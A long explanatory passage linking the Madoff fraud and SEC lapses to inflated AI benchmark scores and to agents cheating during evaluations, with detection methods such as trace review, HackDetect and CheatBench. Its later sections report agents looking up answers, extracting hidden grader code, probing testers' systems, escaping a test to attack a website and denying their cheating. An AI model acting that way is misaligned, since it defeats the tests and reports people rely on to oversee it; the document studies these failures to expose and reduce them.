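Sceptics quoted in the article wondered why Madoff let other firms keep the performance fees. If his method worked, he could have collected the fees himself, or borrowed from banks and kept all the profits. He replied that he was happy with the commissions and didn't want the work of marketing a fund. The arrangement makes more sense for a Ponzi scheme, because the fees gave other firms a reason to bring him new deposits.

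The feeders' clients were two steps away from Madoff's supposed trades. Because Madoff was the broker as well as the manager, the feeders themselves relied on statements from his own firm. The hedge fund manager also told the SEC that the firm's auditor was a related party. The best check would have been to look for Madoff's trades in the records of the clearing house and the NASD, but even a feeder with serious doubts could not have done this, because those records were closed to investors and their auditors.

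Ordinary investors mostly trusted their account statements. One victim told Kotz that he had been worried about earning steady returns while everyone else was losing money. Then, three days before Madoff confessed, he received a statement that showed the money as still there. He asked Kotz whether people who get a bank statement go to the bank to check that the cash is there.

Successful withdrawals gave clients equally misleading reassurance, because a Ponzi scheme also pays promptly as long as new deposits cover withdrawals. Until deposits fall short, a client is about as likely to get money out of a Ponzi scheme as out of an honest fund, so the likelihood ratio of a successful withdrawal is close to 1. The hedge fund manager wrote in the email that because the feeders were closed to new investors, others were always waiting to replace anyone who left, and Madoff had never faced a serious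 demand for cash.

The SEC's failures added to this false confidence. When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had already examined him, and Kotz found that this persuaded more people and firms to invest. One sophisticated hedge fund professional told Kotz that seeing Markopolos's complaint had made him certain Madoff was not running a Ponzi scheme, because he assumed the SEC would look at it carefully and could not miss a fraud of that kind.

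His reasoning would have been sound if the SEC had been good at finding Ponzi schemes. Suppose an investor thinks that a fund has a 17% chance of being a fraud, and that honest funds always pass an examination. If examiners catch 90% of frauds, a pass cuts the probability to about 2%. If they catch only 5%, because they never contact anyone outside the firm, it falls only to about 16%. Madoff told people that the SEC had examined him but not how, which the investor needed to know.

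### Professionals who had doubts

Some professionals thought that Madoff was earning real returns illegally by front-running, which would have taken money from his brokerage customers and given it to his investors. Others quoted in the 2001 article thought that he might sometimes be subsidising the funds with profits from his brokerage business. An investor who believed either theory would have had a selfish reason to stay invested and keep quiet.

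Kotz told the senators that many people who had looked into Madoff suspected something illegal but not necessarily a Ponzi scheme, and that this may be why more of them did not complain. He did not say how many of them had invested with Madoff. So it is plausible that some investors stayed because they thought the crime benefited them, but his evidence does not show how common this was.

The hedge fund manager who emailed the SEC in 2003 was a managing director at a firm that invests in other hedge funds. The SEC redacted the names of the sender and the firm in its published copy of the email. The firm had looked into Madoff in 1998 and again in 2003. Unlike the SEC, it had asked some of the largest brokers, including UBS and Merrill Lynch, whether they traded index options with Madoff, and they said they never had. The email refers to Madoff's investors as other people, which suggests that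 the sender's firm was not one of them.

The firm whose emails the SEC found in 2004 had money with Madoff. One of its employees had concluded, like Markopolos, that the exchange was too small for Madoff's options trades. The employee also ruled out private trades, because nobody could find a firm willing to take the other side of trades that large. Kotz does not name the firm or say whether it then withdrew its investment.

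A news item headed *sec releases 477 page report on how it missed madoff* says that Renaissance, a hedge fund company known for its mathematical trading, was sceptical of Madoff but didn't tell the SEC because it assumed the agency was keeping watch. If so, some investors were relying on the SEC to find a fraud while the SEC was waiting for somebody to bring it proof.

Many other firms looked at Madoff and decided not to invest. Kotz found that they had noticed the same warning signs as the SEC, without its legal power to demand information. Their task was easier in one respect, because they did not have to prove fraud. An investor who sees a 17% chance of fraud should invest elsewhere. A regulator cannot charge someone on that basis, but it can ask a clearing house for records.

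By declining to invest, these firms protected only themselves. They had little to gain by accusing a powerful man in their own industry. Several people who had investigated Madoff privately were still so nervous in 2009 that they asked Kotz to keep their names out of his report, and some called again after it was published to make sure he had. Markopolos, who did accuse Madoff, sent his complaints unsigned and says he feared for his life.

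### The hindsight objection

Hindsight makes it easy to judge the SEC unfairly. Kotz's staff knew that Madoff was guilty before they began, and could search years of emails for his name. The officials they were judging had received the complaints over 16 years, in different offices, among a huge number of others. By 2009 the SEC was receiving more than 700,000 tips and complaints a year, roughly 190 for each of its about 3,650 employees.

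Most warnings of this kind are also false. Even with the best of the hedge fund screens, about nine in ten warnings would have been wrong, and the screen missed about half of the funds known to have misreported. A regulator who dropped other work to investigate every suspiciously smooth record would waste most of that effort and have less time to look for frauds with ordinary-looking returns.

The warnings about Madoff were also less clear at the time than they seem now. In his first submission, Markopolos allowed that Madoff might simply be talented or lucky. The hedge fund manager also wrote in the email that the returns might come from exceptional talent, and did not use the words "fraud" or "Ponzi". The private firms that declined to invest look wise in retrospect, but we do not know how many honest managers they turned down for similar reasons. Markopolos counted more than 339 funds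 of funds that had invested in Madoff's scheme, so many professionals had reached the opposite conclusion.

These points are a reasonable defence of anyone who read about Madoff's returns in 2001 and did nothing, but a much weaker defence of the later inquiries. The SEC opened an investigation because of Markopolos's 2005 complaint, and almost everyone Kotz asked said that such a detailed complaint was very unusual.

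The high rate of false alarms is a reason to make a simple check early. No such check was possible for Yorkville's loans, which were not traded, but Madoff claimed to own shares in some of the largest American companies, and a central record of such holdings already existed. If nine out of ten suspicious managers are honest, a request to the clearing house would quickly clear most of those who trade American shares.

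The examiners had thought of this by December 2003, five years before the scheme collapsed, when the Washington team drafted its letter to the NASD.

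## AI developers who inflate benchmark scores

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores, which customers read much as investors read a fund's monthly returns. Developers can't invent scores as freely as Madoff invented returns, because outsiders can run many of the benchmarks themselves. It is safer for a dishonest developer to get a real score that readers will misinterpret.

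### Three ways to get a misleading score

The crudest way to inflate a benchmark score is to put the test questions in the training data. *CoEval* (2026) reports an experiment in which a very small model memorised 200 public science questions. It outranked GPT-4o-mini, a far more capable model from OpenAI, on those questions, but its lead disappeared on 100 new ones.

A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without training it on the test questions, for example by writing thousands of similar ones or teaching it the expected answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing". This tuning is hard to distinguish from legitimate training, since a model that practises coding problems may become better at coding. It is misleading only to the extent that the score rises more than the ability does.

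A developer can also inflate scores by leaving out bad results, or by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Suppose ten versions of a model would each average 60% on a benchmark, and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which is about right for a 200-question test. The best of the ten will typically score about 65%. If the developer picks a different winner for each benchmark, every score in the results table is inflated by a similar amount, and no single version can match them all.

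Meta seems to have inflated benchmark scores for Llama 4, a family of models it released in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was well placed to know, so this is fairly good evidence of selective reporting. But in the quoted remarks he doesn't say which benchmarks he meant or how much the scores rose. The surest way to find out would be to run the released models on every benchmark for which Meta reported scores.

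### How Soofi S trained on its own exam

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, a language model for German and English. Its reported strengths included GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions. The consortium later explained in its technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), that the model had trained on reworded versions of those questions.

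The consortium had meant to train only on reworded practice questions, which many benchmarks provide separately from the test. It used practice questions from 25 benchmarks, and its software chose files by their labels. But GPQA has no practice questions, and its entire test is labeled "train" by default on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data, so the software selected the test questions.

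The team tracked the model's scores throughout the later stages of training and noticed nothing odd. Its GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 correct answers to 86, and some of that gain may have been real. Over the same period, the model gained 18.3 points on a coding benchmark and 9.0 on a set of science and maths questions.

The published scores gave only a slightly better clue. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that Soofi S originally beat Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, while the two were within about a point of each other on two broader tests of academic knowledge. A careful reader might have wondered about that contrast, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in twenty. Soofi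 S also led by 15.4 points on a set of maths problems for which nobody has reported a leak.

Outsiders found the leak soon after the release by reading the consortium's published training data. The consortium confirmed it, removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for every model. It also withdrew a group of supposedly held-out tests, because GPQA was among them. According to The Decoder, the consortium said that a separate evaluation with secret questions had confirmed its other results. But Ellamind, the company that ran that evaluation, belongs to the consortium, so the check was not independent.

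This seems to have been an honest mistake, since a developer trying to cheat probably wouldn't have published the evidence. A developer that made the same mistake but kept its training data secret might never have been caught.

### Models that recite the test

If a developer releases a model but not its training data, outsiders can still look for test questions in the model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes doing this with four base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The testers gave each model some solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it answered.

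Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced four programming problems in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". Counting only exact matches of both question and answer, it reproduced 96% of the HumanEval coding benchmark and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

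A model that was not trained on a benchmark has almost no chance of reproducing one of its long questions word for word, typing error included, so a match like this is very strong evidence of contamination. It is much weaker evidence of deliberate cheating, because copies of popular benchmarks are widespread online and a developer can collect them by accident. A model that reproduces no questions may also be contaminated, since reworded questions like those in the Soofi S data would never count as exact matches.

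The testers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Giving no credit for leaked questions drops ERNIE from first place to last, but this is too harsh, because a model could have solved some of them without having seen them. If each model could have solved two-thirds of the leaked questions it got right, ERNIE would still come first. The questions certainly leaked, but it is unclear how much this inflated ERNIE's score.

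Models that work as agents show similar signs. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When testers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks. This example alone is weak evidence, since many textbooks give standard ranges for choirs. In a better test, Schaeffer and Räuker, whose audit the paper describes, edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule. The model stated hidden rules in 23% of its attempts, whereas its predecessor never did.

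Zheng, Lin and colleagues cite an even simpler check by OpenAI. Given only the ID number of a task in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task and its official solution.

### Comparing public questions with fresh ones

Testers can give AI models a changed version of a test, as Chicago's schools did with suspect classes. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

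The paper suggests that these models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks, which is plausible, but the changed tasks may also be harder. Chicago dealt with this problem by retesting some classes that nobody suspected, whereas this comparison includes no model known to be free of overfitting. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) has the same weakness. Six older models lost an average of 7.0 points when the testers reworded questions to refer to things indirectly, but indirect wording could also confuse a model that had never seen the originals.

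A model's scores on two sets of questions can easily differ by several points for innocent reasons. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 secret ones. The 28 models it tested scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions, whereas contamination would have raised those scores. If the public questions had happened to be the easier ones, honest developers might have seemed to be cheating.

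A benchmark's creators can measure any difference in difficulty between its public and private questions by testing models before they publish any questions. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, did this at Meta with 820 new problems. They kept all of them private until they had tested the first group of models, then released 615 and kept 205 secret. Any gap between the two sets in those first results must come from the questions or from chance. If the first models scored 2 points higher on the public set and a later model scored 10 points higher, the extra 8 points would be good evidence of contamination or tuning.

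### The Rosetta Stone test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for inflation across the whole industry without writing any new questions. They collected existing scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that each model has a single general ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model whose ability is 0.12 units above the benchmark's difficulty should score 53%. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once, which lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

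To look for gaming, Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks that developers optimise for with ten others. They counted a benchmark as one that developers optimise for if any of eight leading developers had ever published its own score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally difficult.

They then estimated every model's ability twice, once from each group of benchmarks. They included one benchmark in both groups to put the estimates on the same scale, and repeated the comparison with different shared benchmarks. If developers were inflating their scores, the models should look more able on the benchmarks that developers optimise for.

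They did, but only by 0.12 units on average, or about two and a half months of progress at the best models' rate of about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues also divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. Random groups differed by at least as much about one time in five (p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, with an average of 0.22), so the test found no statistically significant inflation.

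However, the test could have missed substantial inflation. If the differences between random groups follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.22 implies that their standard deviation is roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units. Inflation would then have to reach about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test would probably have missed inflation of 0.14 units, which is the lead OpenAI's GPT-5 has over its earlier model o3.

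The study also averages over all developers, so one company inflating its scores among many honest ones would barely change the result. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study and employs two of its authors. The result is decent evidence against very large inflation across the industry up to 2025, but it provides little evidence about any particular company.

The same method can identify scores that are surprisingly high for a particular model, but these may have an honest explanation. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general ability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code, which would not be a problem for customers who want a model that programs well.

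### When the fault lies in the test

The pattern of a model's answers, like that of the Chicago pupils' answers, can be more informative than the average score. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used such patterns to look for faulty questions rather than dishonest developers.

If a benchmark measures a single ability, strong models should be more likely than weak ones to answer any given question correctly, so success on one question should correlate with success on the others. A question that weak models pass and strong models fail doesn't fit this pattern. For example, one task in a safety benchmark used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote a story about actual birds scored better than models that understood the slang.

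Truong and colleagues calculated how strongly models' results on each question correlated with their results on the rest of the benchmark, then asked experts to check the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 were faulty. An earlier review of GSM8K had found faults in 88 of 997 questions, so a random sample of 50 from that benchmark would include only about four known to be faulty. The method needs varied models, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

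In Chicago, the best sign that a teacher had altered students' answers was that the students got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. A similar check on AI benchmark results could raise false alarms. Truong and colleagues found that many models did unusually well on some of the harder questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, because the models tend to choose "All of the above" whenever it is available, and it is usually correct.

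Faulty tests can also make good models look bad. One automatic grader accepted "$7" as the answer to a GSM8K question but rejected "$7.00". DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before reviewers corrected the benchmark and second from the top afterwards. An investigator who compared the original scores might have suspected the models ranked above DeepSeek-R1 of cheating.

When Droste and colleagues first tested their model, Soofi S, on a set of maths problems, it scored 9.8%, and Nemotron 3 Nano scored 5.6%. They found that the testing software was cutting off long solutions before the models reached an answer. After this was fixed, Soofi S scored 79.4% and Nemotron 3 Nano scored 64.0%.

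## AI agents that cheat during a test

An AI agent can use its tools to cheat while a test is running, for example by searching the web for a published solution or looking for the answer in nearby files. Researchers often call this reward hacking, since training rewards models for scoring well and cheating is one way to do it. Developers who inflate a benchmark score usually do so before or after the test instead, by training on the questions or publishing only the best results.

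A score shows only whether the agent reached the right answer. The trace also shows how the agent reached it, but traces are long, and many published scores come from runs whose traces nobody has read. So it matters how much cheating an outsider could detect from the scores alone.

### Attempts that leave no mark on the score

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cheating in its tests of hacking skill. An agent in these tests has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. It is supposed to hack, but only within the task's limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

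AISI examined 475 runs from each of five models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If the runs were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap that large between two models equally likely to cheat. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI suspects that how developers train a model matters more than how capable it is.

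AISI could have detected almost none of this from the scores alone, because a failed attempt to cheat gets the same mark as an honest failure, and a successful one gets the same mark as a real solution. It found the attempts by having another language model read the traces. That model can miss attempts, so the true rates may be higher. Staff also review traces by hand before AISI publishes a capability result. AISI says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has affected those results, but it cannot count the cases that both checks missed.

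In one run, AISI had made a setup error that left the task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. If the model had found the flag, the score alone would have proved that it cheated, because an honest attempt could not succeed.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not reliably admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

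The models' written reasoning was not much more reliable. It often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The actions in a trace are better evidence than the reasoning because the tester's software records them. The clearing house's records were better evidence than Madoff's own statements for the same reason.

### Equal scores from unequal work

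*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) shows how little one can learn from a score. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 challenges from Cybench, a benchmark built from past hacking contests. The agents could search the web, where people have published solutions to many of these challenges. Each model tried each challenge under three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 traces.

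When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models passed 210 times and cheated in 78 of those passes (37.1%). Only one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, never tried to cheat, and it passed none of the challenges.

Three models passed exactly 19 of the 23 challenges. The table shows how many of their passes involved no cheating under each set of instructions.

| Model | Passes with no instruction | Clean passes with no instruction | Clean passes when told to solve it legitimately | Clean passes when also threatened with failure |
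|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |

Someone who saw only the scores would have judged the three models equal, and a score of 19 out of 23 is not suspicious for a strong model.

The number of clean passes is also a poor measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.8 had only eight clean passes at first but 20 when the instructions told it to solve the challenges legitimately, so it had evidently been looking up answers to problems it could solve. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between the average pass rate of 41.5% and the average clean rate of 26.1% to cheating. That is accurate as a description of how the models passed, but the gap probably overstates how much the scores exaggerated ability. Under the strictest instructions, the clean rate rose to 34.4%, which suggests that the scores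 exaggerated ability by about 7 percentage points rather than 15. Each model tried each challenge only once per set of instructions, so the results for single models are noisy.

The stricter instructions cut the share of runs with attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The milder instructions had mixed effects. Google's Gemini 3 Flash cheated in 30% of runs with no instruction, in 70% when told to work legitimately, and in none when threatened with failure.

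One can also dispute whether all of this was cheating. In the runs with no instruction, nobody had told the agents not to use their search tool, so some of those searches might not count as cheating under AISI's definition. But a pass that relies on a published solution is still poor evidence of hacking skill, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

An earlier audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found few cases of cheating, partly because it used a narrower definition. NIST looked for Cybench tasks that agents had solved by finding flags or solutions online, and identified three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted failed attempts and agents that searched their own test environment for the answer.

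### Why METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol

In AISI's and Dreadnode's tests, cheating hid inside ordinary-looking scores. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating was so frequent that it determined the result.

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR said it detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

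The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

A modest amount of cheating can move a time horizon this far because the estimate extrapolates from the longest tasks. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. If its success rate falls along a standard S-shaped curve each time the task length doubles, the rate will reach 50% at about 19 hours. If cheating raises its success rate on the eight-hour tasks to 70%, the curve flattens and doesn't reach 50% until about 210 hours.

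None of the three ways of counting is satisfactory, and METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have, although the Dreadnode results suggest that it sometimes could. Discarding the attempts would be reasonable if the model cheated on a random selection of tasks, but doing so left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

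A reported horizon of 270 hours would probably have aroused suspicion even without traces. METR itself used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. But cheating has to be extreme to be noticed this way. In the example above, if cheating raised success on the eight-hour tasks by only two percentage points, the horizon would rise from 19 hours to about 25, which would look like ordinary progress.

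OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, because METR had seen confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Tests that remove the opportunity

A tester can avoid having to decide how to count cheating by retesting the model without the chance to cheat, as Chicago's schools did when they guarded the answer sheets. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did this with SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real bugs in public software projects. People have already fixed those bugs, so an agent with web access can sometimes find the solution instead of working it out.

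Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor didn't know which runs had passed. In 57% of the traces, the agent had found the fix on the web, and in 9% it had found the fix in the project's version history, which was included with the task. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix.

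Cursor then hid the version history and blocked internet access, except to the sites that supply standard software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus 4.8's score fell much less than one might expect from the audit. About 55 of its 87.1 points came from retrieved answers, but it lost only 14.1 points when it could no longer retrieve them. If all the lost points came from those tasks, it could solve about three-quarters of them by itself. The trace shows how often a model cheats, and the second test shows how much the cheating raised its score. Readers who confuse the two figures will badly underestimate the model's ability.

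A score can also fall because the restricted test is harder, for example if the agent can no longer read technical documentation. In Cursor's results, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost less than one point under the same restrictions, so these did not make the tasks much harder for every model. The older model serves as a control, like the Chicago classes that nobody suspected, but an imperfect one, because a newer model may also make better use of legitimate web pages.

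On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, restricting access made the progress between models look smaller. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with open access (91.2% to 76.3%), but by 6 points with restricted access.

Comparing two scores from different conditions was enough to reveal these gaps without reading any traces, although either score alone would have looked normal. Cursor has a commercial interest, since it promotes its own benchmark as less vulnerable to lookups. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, a result that a company trying to flatter itself would be unlikely to publish.

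Some testers now routinely remove opportunities to cheat. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that when it runs another version of the benchmark, it blocks network access and deletes the project history from after each bug report.

Such measures only work against shortcuts that the tester has thought of. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a program that looks for shortcuts the tester has missed. It examines how a benchmark awards marks, searches for weaknesses and tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. On nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, it got a nearly perfect score without solving a single task. It found 219 flaws in total, such as grading software that relied on files the agent could change.

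BenchJack shows what an agent could do, but not what agents usually do. An agent that exploited the same flaws on only a few hard tasks would avoid the attention that a perfect score would attract. Wang and colleagues mention a coding model that had copied about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench from the projects' histories. Its developers claimed a score of 81.4%, which was believable at the time.

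Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks, alternating between attacking and fixing them. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this reduced the share of tasks open to such exploits from nearly 100% to under 10%. Within three rounds, BenchJack could find no exploitable tasks in two of the four.

### Automated trace review

Reading transcripts of AI agents' work by hand is slow. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, the data-sharing website, while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that investigators had six days to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

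Most large audits therefore have a language model read the traces first. Kouremetis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that it overlooked cheating in traces of more than 100 messages. The average run had about 111. They added a program that searched for telltale words and commands, had Sonnet reconsider the cases where it and the program disagreed, and had a person settle any remaining disagreements. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models tested, and had the second-lowest cheating rate. The extra checks make it less likely that Sonnet judged itself leniently, but a different judge would have been a better choice.

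Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, designed a more systematic method, HackDetect. It begins by working out what the task was meant to test and which information the agent was not supposed to have. It then searches the trace for suspicious events and gives them to a language model one at a time, along with the relevant files. The model must answer three questions:

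1. Did the test expose a shortcut?
2. Did the agent use it?
3. Did the agent get marks for the result?

HackDetect treats a score as misleading only if all three answers are yes. An agent that opens a hidden answer file but never uses it has not inflated its score. The language model must cite the exact place in the trace for each claim, and HackDetect rejects any citation that doesn't match the trace.

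Where a comparison score exists, Shao and colleagues measure the inflation directly:

inflation = score with the shortcut − score without it

In one task, an agent had to design an efficient procedure for sorting numbers. A design with 60 comparisons was already public, and the agent wrote it out and received full marks. HackDetect classed this score as misleading because the trace showed no sign that the agent had searched for a solution. The agent broke no rule and may have remembered the design from its training, so this case is closer to contamination than to misconduct.

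Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. In 67.0% of the traces from one science benchmark, they found evidence that shortcuts existed and that agents used them. Where they could compare scores, the shortcuts added 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is full marks. These cases show that inflation can be very large, but not how large it typically is.

On a set of 53 labelled traces, HackDetect flagged 76% of the traces that contained cheating (its recall), and 94% of the traces it flagged did contain cheating (its precision).

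HackDetect's precision would be lower where cheating is rarer, for the same reason that most of the hedge fund flags were wrong. Its figures would fit, for example, a test in which it caught 16 of 21 cheated traces and wrongly flagged one of 32 honest ones. At those error rates, about 73% of its flags would be right if one run in ten involved cheating, but only about 20% if one in a hundred did. With so few traces, the real error rates could easily be quite different.

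A cheaper alternative is to check the agent's work with extra tests that the agent couldn't see. A program that only reproduces the expected answers should fail on new questions. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this method with trace review on programming tasks designed to make cheating easy. A language model that read the traces was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. This is fairly direct evidence that reading traces detects cheating better than checking scores, at least for blatant cheating at programming.

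### CheatBench's planted temptations

Most of these studies looked for cheating in tests built for another purpose. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), most of them from the Center for AI Safety, instead designed the tasks in *CHEATBENCH* to find out how readily agents cheat. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, and most contain a clue that leads to a way of cheating. In one task, the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image file contains a note that points to another file with the coordinates. Noticing the note does not count as cheating, but trying to read or use the coordinates does.

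The ten categories include mathematical research, creative writing and board games. In every category except sycophancy, a language model or a program checks the record of each run for attempts to cheat. Phan and colleagues measure sycophancy by how far a model shifts its estimates towards what the user wants to hear. The overall score is the average of the ten category scores. Of the nine agents tested, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, scoring 11.2%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated most, scoring 77.9%.

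In some of the tasks, a high score would itself reveal cheating. In one, the agent must count the roughly 900 to 1,100 pieces of a jigsaw by eye. The checking program accepts only a planted eight-digit number, so an honest agent cannot pass, and the chance of guessing the number in three tries is about 3 in 90 million. A pass therefore means that the agent obtained the planted answer. Most benchmarks cannot use this method because they also have to measure ability. The method also misses agents that cheat but still fail, such as those that break the rules by counting the pieces with a program, so Phan and colleagues needed the traces even for these tasks.

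One trace shows why testers should look at actions as well as reasoning. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein, and the checking program had rejected seven of its attempts. It found a colleague's designs and wrote that it shouldn't look at them because that would misrepresent its abilities, but it opened the file in its next action.

Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent ignored the opportunities to cheat that they had planned, not that it is honest. In their own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had by far the lowest overall score and did not cheat at all in five categories, yet it cheated in 62% of the mathematical research runs. Testing it only on creative writing and board games would have missed this cheating.

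The samples are also small. Opus 5.5 never cheated in its 20 runs of a drawing competition, but a model that cheated 10% of the time would still get through 20 runs without cheating about one time in eight.

The results also depend heavily on details of the setup. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs when Meta's own software connected it to its tools, and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. Adding the words "Don't cheat!" cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 47.4% to 2.8%, but that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only from 74.9% to 58.9%. A developer could therefore make a model look far more honest by testing it with a short reminder that customers will not use.

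### Whether newer models cheat less

For much of 2026, newer models seemed to be cheating more. Cursor's restrictions lowered Opus 4.8's score by up to 14 points and Opus 4.6's by less than one. On matched CheatBench tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than their successors. The older models found fewer of the planted clues, but they also acted less often on the ones they found, so a lack of skill doesn't fully explain their lower cheating rates.

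The trend was not uniform. Cursor found smaller gaps and no similar rise among GPT models, and AISI saw no clear link between capability and cheating. Wang and colleagues also cite METR's finding that two older models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

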